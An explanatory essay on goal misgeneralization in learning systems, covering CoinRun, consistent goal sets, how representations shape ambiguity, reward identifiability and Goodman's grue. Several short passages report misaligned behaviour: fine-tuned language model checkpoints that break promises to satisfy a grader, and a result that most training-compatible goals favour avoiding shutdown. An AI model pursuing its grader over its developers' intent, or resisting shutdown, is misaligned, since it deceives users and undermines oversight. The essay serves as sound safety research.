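# How a learner's representation determines which goals its training leaves open

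## What training leaves open about a goal

Designers train a machine learning system to pursue a goal by supplying examples or rewards that fit the goal, and an optimization procedure adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well on them. But training data usually fit more than one goal. A system can do what its designers wanted throughout training and then competently pursue a different goal in a new situation, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. Which goals training leaves open depends partly on the data and partly on how the system represents the world.

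The standard example comes from CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game. An agent (the program that chooses the moves) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 100,000 automatically generated levels by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

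The raw score hides this because the coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way, and it picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only cycled through three rightward moves picked it up in 55.50%. They also found the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain how a model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

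### The set of goals that fit

An *objective*, or goal, is a function that scores situations or outcomes, and the trained system acts to make that score high. The designers' *intended goal* in CoinRun was to reach the coin. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy*, an unintended objective that agrees with the intended goal on the training data. The *hypothesis class* is the set of objectives that the learner can express or reach, and the *consistent set* is the subset that fits everything seen in training. *Goal ambiguity* exists when two objectives in the consistent set agree on the training data but call for different behaviour elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun case with two rewards, R, which gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′, which gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. These rewards are equal on the training levels but differ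 on the test levels.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the consistent set a formal definition under the name "training-compatible goal set". They divide the possible states of the environment into those the agent visited in training, $S_{\text{train}}$, and the rest, $S_{\text{ood}}$ (for "out of distribution"). A goal is a list of numbers $\theta$, one reward for each state. Write $\theta^*$ for the reward used in training and $f(\theta^*)$ for the behaviour it produced. The set is then

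$$G_T = \{\theta : \text{for every } s \in S_{\text{train}},\ f(\theta^*)(s) \in \arg\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)\}$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect, counting by $\theta$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. In words: a goal belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited, the action the trained agent takes is a best action by that goal's lights.

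The definition requires a goal to fit the agent's actions but not the reward numbers, so many goals qualify. If ties count, a reward of zero everywhere qualifies, since every action is then as good as any other. The definition also leaves the rewards of unvisited states almost unconstrained. Krakovna and Kramar shuffle those rewards to prove, under further assumptions, that most goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly but must not make it worthwhile to leave the visited ones, or the observed behaviour would no longer be optimal. This restriction has no effect in CoinRun, because no move takes the agent from a level with the coin at the end to a level with the coin somewhere else.

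*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition with the same structure. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that the method may then output an agent that pursues the wrong objective. They also explicitly assume, as Krakovna and Kramar do implicitly, that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables.

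### When the goals come apart

An ambiguity in the consistent set does not always lead to misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues proposed two necessary conditions in 2022. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations; otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences and fails in new levels. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. These conditions are not sufficient, since an agent that meets both might still have learned to pursue the intended goal, the coin. Langosco and colleagues regard them as weak conditions that almost every real-world problem satisfies.

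An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a grid game in which apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. The training data contained evidence against the goal of collecting shields, since apples had earned reward and shields never had, but too little to change what the agent learned.

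Definitions that require an exact fit miss such cases, but later work covers them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts training levels by whether they separate a proxy from the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, and moving the coin generally makes it distinguishing. The constant C also sets a threshold that the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization lacks. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, that definition requires "low" reward in the test without fixing how low.

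Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops within ε of the best achievable average. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training can end with that policy. In practice, the consistent set therefore includes goals that conflict slightly with the training data. The share of distinguishing levels needed to remove these goals varies. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training still led to misgeneralization until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, but in the third, 1% was enough to prevent it.

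One remedy is to have an adversary search for training levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an agent trained this way does not learn to pursue the proxy goal. In experiments, the method helped in most cases, but it failed when levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy were too rare for the adversary to find, or when the adversary's estimate of the best possible score was wrong. The method also requires a reward signal that favours the true goal on those levels.

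A language model may have learned to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of doing what its developers intended. The two objectives call for the same behaviour wherever the grader rewards what the developers intended. More varied training may not separate them, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. The copy trained on documents saying that the grader rewards task completion broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time, compared with 9%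 for the copy trained on documents saying that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Many members of the consistent set differ only on paper. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Less obviously, neither does *potential shaping*, which takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states where the game is over) and replaces the reward $R_1$ with

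$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows and γ, slightly below 1, is the rate at which later rewards lose weight. Add up the extra terms along a whole playthrough and they cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy loses that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

If Φ is the agent's distance from the left edge of a CoinRun level, the shaped reward adds a bonus for each step to the right and a penalty for each step to the left. It then closely resembles the proxy, which rewards reaching the right-hand end. But its best policies are exactly those of the plain coin reward, wherever the coin lies, because the accumulated bonus is cancelled when the game ends. The proxy's best policies are not guaranteed to match those of the coin reward.

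Skalse and colleagues make the comparison systematic. For each source of data, they work out which changes to the reward leave the data the same (the *ambiguity*), and for each use of the reward, they work out which changes leave the result the same (the *ambiguity tolerance*). Ambiguity is a problem only where it exceeds the tolerance. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends one such result, for agents that choose with some randomness, to a setting that includes continuous state spaces. With the starting distribution and the dynamics fixed, optimal behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes where the policy never goes. Shaping is harmless, but the places where the policy never goes include levels where the coin has been moved.

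Ambiguity about the reward may also be harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a jump lands on a box half the time and on the floor half the time. One reward pays 1 for either landing, and a second pays 2 for the box and 0 for the floor. Both make the jump worth 1 on average, so no behaviour in this game can distinguish them. If the game changes so that the jump always ends on the floor, the jump is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward that was equivalent in training can assign actions any expected values. The result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as these do.

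Langosco and colleagues take their names for the two kinds from Amin and Singh (2016). "Representational unidentifiability" covers rescaling and the like, and "experimental unidentifiability" covers differences that would show up in some other situation. "Representational" here refers to different ways of writing down one set of preferences, not to how a learner represents what it observes.

### Three levels at which to define a coin

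Krakovna and Kramar attach rewards to whole states of the game, which a network playing CoinRun cannot access directly. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such network, whose only input was a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. An objective over *raw observations* is a function of those numbers. At this level a coin is a small cluster of yellowish pixels, and "coin at the right" and "coin at the left" are different sets of pixels with no built-in connection.

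A network turns the image into an internal code, its *representation*, and an objective over *learned features* depends on the image only through that code. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, Hilton and colleagues found features that respond to coins, left-facing walls, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms. The coin detector can be wrong. At one point it responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which raised the network's estimate of success from 95% to 98% for a single step. An objective that scored the detector's activity would have counted that shape as a coin.

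At the level of *abstract concepts*, the coin is an object in the game. It is still there when an enemy passes in front of it, and it would be the same coin if an artist redrew it in blue. A system has to infer this object from images, which makes it a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model of the world that the system never observes directly. The designers' goal belongs to this level, since they meant the coin and not its pixels. But the proxy, "the end of the level", is just as abstract, and a learner with both concepts could still have learned the wrong goal.

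### Three questions, and an assumption

A change of level can alter the size of the consistent set, whether it contains the intended goal, and which member training selects. Size is only worth measuring after merging goals that differ harmlessly, since otherwise rescaling alone makes the set infinite. A small set is not necessarily a good one, because a learner with no feature that responds to coins might have few goals left open, none of them the intended one. Even if the set contains the intended goal, training may not select it. Shah and colleagues note that selection depends on the learner's built-in biases and on chance effects such as its random starting parameters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Both "yellow thing" and "line" fitted the training, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

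All of this assumes that a trained system has an objective. Krakovna and Kramar list this first among their simplifying assumptions. Shah and colleagues avoid the assumption by asking only whether the system's behaviour amounts to performing some task well, regardless of its internal workings.

Some evidence suggests that the assumption is reasonable for small agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object using part of the data. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often, although nothing in training required its choices to be consistent in this way.

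It is hard to say which objective the CoinRun agent had, because its two parts suggest different ones. The *critic*, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the *actor*, which picks moves, went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A single language model may also have different objectives on different inputs, such as satisfying its grader on coding tasks and something closer to satisfying the user in ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, and it is sensible to restrict claims about other objectives in the same way.

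## How a representation adds and removes ambiguities

A game much simpler than CoinRun can show how a representation changes the consistent set. An agent touches objects, and three yes/no attributes describe each touch: whether the object is a coin, whether it is yellow, and whether it is at the end of the level. These attributes give eight kinds of situation, each written as three digits in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 111 is a yellow coin at the end, and 010 is a yellow object before the end that is not a coin. The designers want the agent to touch coins, so under their intended goal the four kinds that begin with 1 are good and the other four are bad. In training they label only two kinds, 111 as good and 000 as bad.

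An objective in this game is a rule that labels each kind of situation good or bad, and it belongs to the consistent set if it gives 111 and 000 the same labels the designers did. Krakovna and Kramar require only that a goal fit the agent's actions. Matching labels is a stricter test, but it makes the set easy to count, because with only two possible scores we don't first have to merge objectives that differ only by rescaling or shaping.

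A representation $\varphi$ assigns a code $\varphi(x)$ to each situation $x$. An objective over that representation has the form $g(x) = h(\varphi(x))$, where $h$ is a rule that labels each code good or bad. Two situations with the same code therefore get the same label. For now, $h$ can be any such rule.

### Coarser codes leave fewer objectives

If the code records all three attributes, the learner can tell all eight kinds apart. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to call eight kinds good or bad. The two labels settle two of the eight values and leave six open, so $2^6 = 64$ objectives fit the training data.

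If the code records only coin and position, there are four codes, and training settles two of them (11 is good and 00 is bad). That leaves $2^2 = 4$ objectives: "coin", "at the end", "coin and at the end", and "coin or at the end". If the code records only whether the object is a coin, training settles both codes, and only the intended goal remains.

The sets shrink for a general reason. Call $\varphi$ *coarser* than another representation $\psi$ if $\varphi$'s code is a function of $\psi$'s, so that $\varphi(x) = k(\psi(x))$ for some $k$. Any objective over $\varphi$ then satisfies

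$$h(\varphi(x)) = h(k(\psi(x)))$$

and the right-hand side is a function of $\psi$'s code. Every objective in $\varphi$'s class is therefore also in $\psi$'s class. Whether an objective fits the training data does not depend on which code expresses it, so $\psi$'s consistent set contains all of $\varphi$'s.

The same argument, in reverse, shows how a representation adds ambiguities. If a network learns a new feature and keeps its old ones, its code becomes finer, and objectives that it could not express before may also be consistent with its training. The argument does not apply to two codes when neither is a function of the other, such as a code for colour alone and a code for coin alone.

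Replacing a code with another that separates the same situations leaves the same objectives open, as long as $h$ can be any rule. For example, a code that records coin, colour and whether the number of yeses is odd still determines all three attributes, so it leaves the same 64 objectives.

Every learner has to give up most objectives to learn any. Two labels can come out in four ways, so a learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same data can end up with at most four objectives, and be exactly right about at most four of the 256 objectives. *Limitations on Inductive Learning* uses counting arguments to prove a general upper bound on how many concepts a learner can reliably learn. It also reports tests of three algorithms, including back-propagation in neural networks, on concepts over three yes/no attributes. All three did very poorly.

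### Whether a situation is new depends on the code

A situation is ambiguous if two members of the consistent set disagree about it. If the set has at least one member and $h$ can be any rule, the ambiguous situations are exactly those whose codes did not occur in training.

The proof has two cases. If $x$ has the same code as a training situation $s$, every consistent objective gives $x$ the label of $s$, so they all agree about $x$. If the code of $x$ did not occur in training, reversing any consistent objective's score for that code alone gives a new objective that still fits every training label but disagrees with the old one about $x$.

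This reversal pairs the members of the consistent set, so exactly half classify $x$ as good and half as bad. Vidal notes this in *Unbiased Learner* for a learner that can express every possible rule. The online textbook ArtInt concludes that such a learner cannot generalize, because its training examples imply nothing about examples it has not seen. A coarser code is one way to allow generalization, because a new situation may have the same code as one seen in training.

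101 is a coin at the end that is not yellow. For a learner whose code records all three attributes, 101 is new, and it is good under 32 of the 64 consistent objectives and bad under the other 32. If the code records only coin and position, 101 has the same code as 111 and is good under all four consistent objectives. If the code records only colour, 101 has the same code as 000 and is bad under the only consistent objective. A test for disagreement among consistent objectives would flag 101 only for the first learner, although one of the other two is wrong about it.

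### When the code cannot express the intended goal

The intended goal is expressible only if situations that differ in value under that goal have different codes. Suppose two situations share a code, but one is good under the intended goal and the other is bad. Every objective in the class gives them the same score, so every objective is wrong about at least one of them. If the training data include both situations with their correct labels, no objective fits and the consistent set is empty. If the data never include such a pair, the set has members, but each is wrong about at least one situation.

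Such a set can contain just one objective. If the code records only colour, the objective that fits the two labels is "yellow". If the code records only *parity*, meaning whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the objective is "an odd number of yeses", because 111 has three yeses and 000 has none.

| Situation | Label in training | "Coin" | "Yellow" | "Odd number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | good | good | good | good |
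| 000 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 100 | none | good | bad | good |
| 010 | none | bad | good | good |
| 001 | none | bad | bad | good |
| 110 | none | good | good | bad |
| 101 | none | good | bad | bad |
| 011 | none | bad | good | bad |

Both objectives are unique and wrong, and each differs from "coin" on four of the six unseen kinds. Two of the four yellow kinds are coins, as are two of the four that are not yellow, and the same is true of the odd and even kinds. Neither code carries any information about coins, so any rule over either code is right about exactly four of the eight kinds. Training guarantees that two of those four are 111 and 000, which leaves only two among the six unseen kinds.

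The size of the consistent set is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A code that records colour and position leaves four objectives, as does the code that records coin and position. But the colour code's four objectives do not include "coin", and each is wrong about four kinds.

Now suppose the designers add a third example, 011, a yellow object at the end that is not a coin, and label it bad. For the learner whose code records only colour, 111 and 011 have the same code but opposite labels, so no goal it can represent fits both. ArtInt describes this kind of failure as a sign that the target lies outside the class, but adds that a single wrong label can also upset the whole method. The parity rule, "an odd number of yeses", still fits, because 011 has two yeses and is labelled bad.

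| What the code records | Number of codes | Objectives left by 111 and 000 | Objectives left after adding 011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, colour and position | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| Coin and position | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Colour and position | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin | 2 | 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) |
| Colour | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| Parity | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

A careful experimenter might well choose the third example, because it differs from 111 only in the coin and so rules out both colour and position. But parity changes whenever any single attribute changes, so removing the coin changes the parity too. To rule out parity, the designers have to change something that should not matter and confirm that the label stays the same. They could use any of the five unlabelled kinds except 100, such as a coin of another colour, 101. Whether real networks rely on features like parity is an empirical question,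 but designers are unlikely to test for a feature they have not thought of.

When no objectives remain in a learner's set, a finer code can fix the problem, but it adds some ambiguity. If the code records coin as well as colour, two objectives, "coin" and "yellow coin", fit all three labels, and one of them is the intended goal.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies this remedy for a learner that observes only some combinations of the features that matter. The "teaching risk" reflects how much the true reward depends on differences the learner cannot observe, and a teacher lowers it by explaining more features. If the teacher could explain any feature, explaining the true reward itself would be enough, so the analysis limits the teacher to a fixed list. In practice, this limit could come from the cost of sensors or the need for features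 that a human learner can interpret.

### Restricting the functions instead of the code

A learner can also keep a fine code but allow fewer functions of it. Suppose the code records all three attributes, but an objective has to be linear. Each attribute has a weight, and the situation counts as good if the weights of the attributes present, plus a constant, total more than zero. Only 104 of the 256 rules have this form. Of those, 33 fit the labels for 111 and 000, and 13 also fit the label for 011, compared with 64 and 32 when any rule is allowed.

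Unlike "coin", parity is not linear. Under parity, 100 and 010 are good, so their totals must add up to more than zero. 110 and 000 are bad, so their totals must add up to zero or less. But both sums equal the weight for coin plus the weight for yellow plus twice the constant, so no choice of weights and constant meets both conditions.

Such a restriction can also determine whether a situation is good or bad when its code never occurred in training. If 000 is bad while 100 and 010 are good, every linear objective that fits these labels also classifies 110 as good. If arbitrary functions were allowed, 110 would remain ambiguous.

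Linear rewards are common in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, and in related methods. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses them partly because they are easier to interpret and partly because its method needs their geometry. In this method, a person judges which of two behaviours is better, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The weights compatible with all the answers form a polytope, a region with flat sides, which is a consistent set in the space of weights.

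### Identifying a reward exactly

With the right features, a restriction can leave exactly one reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an expert whose choices are partly random, so that better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s'|s,a)$ the probability that state $s'$ follows. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

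$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. Here $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. A single expert therefore leaves one free number for every state. This is the shaping ambiguity again: *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a function of the state.

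A second expert helps if it has the same reward but a different environment or discount rate. Its behaviour gives a second formula for $r$, with its own unknown function in place of $v$. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations with $2n$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of states. Adding a constant to the reward does not change either expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward up to such a constant if and only if the system contains $2n - 1$ independent equations.

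Some environments never satisfy this condition, however many experts there are. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A reward for sunshine then adds the same amount to every course of action, so it doesn't change any expert's behavior. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward in such environments cannot be identified, even up to a constant.

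They show this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which fluctuates independently of its decisions. Each takes 20 values, which gives 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 levels of investment, so an unrestricted reward is a list of 8,000 numbers. Identifying the reward up to a constant would take 799 independent equations, but two experts whose productivity fluctuated by different amounts gave only 552.

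The researchers then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The three unknown weights bring the total to 803 unknowns, and the same two experts now provide 803 independent equations. The only reward that fits has weights of 1, 1 and −1. Even the reward's additive constant is now determined, because no weighted sum of the three features has the same nonzero value everywhere.

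Some of the ambiguity in the unrestricted case was harmless. Rolland and colleagues also considered a third environment, in which productivity fluctuated far more. Every reward compatible with the two experts led to optimal behaviour there, even though the experts had not identified the reward. The features were needed to recover the firm's reward, but not to predict what the firm would do in that environment.

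A linear reward can still be ambiguous if it has too many features for the data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another, and infers the responding player's reward from one fixed pair of strategies. Recovering a reward with $d$ features requires that player to have at least $d+1$ actions. The goal is therefore a reward that approximately preserves the player's best responses.

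*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes exactly what remains ambiguous in a linear class. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if the best achievable score, as a function of the weights, does not curve in the direction of their difference. The result applies whether people designed the features by hand or a network learned them beforehand.

### When the restriction is wrong

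The exact answer for the investing firm depends on the firm's reward being a weighted sum of the three features, which is true by construction in this example. If the firm also cared about something else, the equations would generally have no exact solution, so the consistent set would be empty. But real data are noisy, and a procedure that tolerates noise would still return the weights that fit best.

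Robots that learn from people run into this problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. If none of the robot's possible objectives includes that distance, the robot explains the push by changing its objective in some other way, which she did not intend. Tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot estimate how relevant a correction is to the objectives it can express, and learn less from corrections that seem irrelevant. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

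Such a check can miss small misfits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) says that perhaps its biggest limitation is that a class without the person's objective may still explain her behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes the mismatch for slight noise. The more expressive the class, the more varied the data must be to reveal the error. Parity is an extreme case, since it fits all three labels perfectly. The method also cannot tell whether the robot has the wrong objectives or the wrong model of how people act on their objectives.

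*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses errors in that model of behaviour, some of which are harmless. For example, an algorithm might assume Boltzmann rationality, a kind of noisy choice in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. If the real agent chooses differently, the algorithm still learns a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that the agent gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such guarantee if the agent departs from that assumption in any way.

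Errors about the discount rate are much more serious, and the shaping term from the CoinRun example shows why. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.99 cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, because the added terms cancel over time. If the agent's real discount rate is 0.98, they no longer cancel, and each step adds an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can outweigh the true reward.

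Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the error in the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. The same holds for errors about the environment's dynamics. The proofs cover all three standard models of behaviour and exclude only environments in which the agent's actions make no difference.

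A small error in the observed behaviour can also reverse an agent's apparent goal. This can happen when an agent barely cares about its reward, because it then behaves almost at random, as would an agent that barely cares about the opposite reward. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not prevent this, because a large shaping term can supply that size without affecting the agent's preferences.

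These results concern what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so they do not show that a typical learned reward is this far off. They also assume that every reward is possible. Skalse and Abate examine what changes when the class of possible rewards is smaller. Restricting the class never increases the ambiguity, for the same reason that a coarser code never adds objectives, and it can remove ambiguities that cause problems. If a reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, reward can no longer be moved between outcomes of the same action. If a reward can be nonzero for only one transition, no two rewards differ by shaping.

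Removing one source of ambiguity may still leave ambiguities that combine several sources. For example, a shaping term normally depends on the next state, so it falls outside a class of rewards over states and actions. Averaged over the possible next states, the term depends only on the state and action, so it belongs to the class. Skalse and Abate also stress that a restriction helps only if the true reward is in the smaller class and the algorithm always returns a member of that class. Even then, some robustness problems may remain, and they judge the overall picture mostly unchanged.

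### Acting while several rewards remain

A designer who cannot justify a restriction can leave the set large and choose actions with that in mind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the consistent set and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss under the worst reward in the set:

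$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ L(r, x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the data and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The worst-case loss of the best choice then measures how far the data fall short for the purpose at hand.

In one example, Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner does not know these values, but has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The learner has six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards that fit this feedback give answers between −0.62 and 1.02, so the feedback does not determine which policy she prefers.

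The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by about 1.64. When the task is to output a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the data, because the centre of a set can lie outside the set.

The same rule works in the game with coins. Suppose the code records coin and position, and training includes all three labels. This leaves two objectives, "coin" and "coin and at the end". If an agent that minimizes its worst-case loss must choose between a coin in the middle of the level and some other object at the end, it takes the coin, because neither objective ranks the other object higher. The ambiguity remains but does not affect this choice. Without the third label, "at the end" would also be a possible objective. Either option could then be the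 worse one, so the rule would not favour either.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the set. If the code records only colour and training includes only 111 and 000, the set has one member, "yellow". Any choice that is best by that objective then has a calculated worst-case loss of zero. If the agent must choose between a yellow object that is not a coin and a coin of another colour, it takes the yellow object.

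## Why the simplest consistent goal depends on the language used

A learner may favor some goals in the consistent set over others. If it favors the simplest, measured by length, its choice depends on the language in which the goals are written, because changing the language can change which goal is shortest. This complicates a common reply to goal ambiguity, which is that the learner will settle on the simplest goal that fits its training and that this will usually be the intended one. "Reach the coin" looks simpler than "reach the coin, except in levels with an unfamiliar background, where you run to the end" when both are written in English, but the second could be shorter in another language.

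### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if someone observes it before a future date t, say 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and because each was observed before t, each has also been grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet if all emeralds are grue, those first observed after t will be blue.

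Goodman introduced a companion word, *bleen*, to answer the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound with a date in it, whereas "green" is simple. An object is bleen if it is observed before t and blue, or not observed before t and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would need a date to define green, as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen". The definitions mirror each other, so counting words shows which property is simpler only after someone has chosen which words are basic.

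Goodman's own solution was to look at past use. People have often successfully extended "green" from old cases to new ones, and have never done so with "grue". He called this advantage *entrenchment*. A network has no such history at the start of its training.

Goals can have the same structure. A CoinRun level is *familiar* if its background picture appeared in training. The goal *coind* is to reach the coin in familiar levels and the end of the level in all others, and *encoin* is the reverse. Every training level is familiar, so coind fits the training as well as the plain coin goal does.

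| Goal | In a language with words for "coin" and "end" | In a language with words for "coind" and "encoin" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | coin | coind if familiar, otherwise encoin |
| End of level | end | encoin if familiar, otherwise coind |
| Coind | coin if familiar, otherwise end | coind |
| Encoin | end if familiar, otherwise coin | encoin |

The philosopher Richard Swinburne thought that a practical test could decide between green and grue: people can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but not that it is grue. The test doesn't rule out coind, because the background is in the same image as the coin.

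A slight change turns coind, which looks contrived, into an ordinary goal. Suppose a level is instead "familiar" when its coin is at the end, as it was throughout training. Reaching the coin in a familiar level is then the same as reaching the end, so coind becomes "reach the end of the level", the proxy that the CoinRun agent appeared to pursue.

### How much the language can matter

Computer scientists make "simple" precise by measuring *description length*. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the number of bits in the shortest program in language $L$ that outputs $x$. The *invariance theorem* limits how far two general-purpose languages A and B can disagree. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

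$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) presents the proof using an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for $x$ gives an A program for $x$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. The same construction works in the other direction, so $c$ need only be as large as the length of the longer interpreter.

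*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) concludes that the constant is irrelevant for strings that are long enough. For short strings, it can determine which is simpler. Delahaye and Zenil note that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that for any two strings one can construct a language that reverses which is simpler. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, similarly notes that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov hoped that "reasonable" languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits would still be enough to change which goal is simplest among goals that take a sentence to state.

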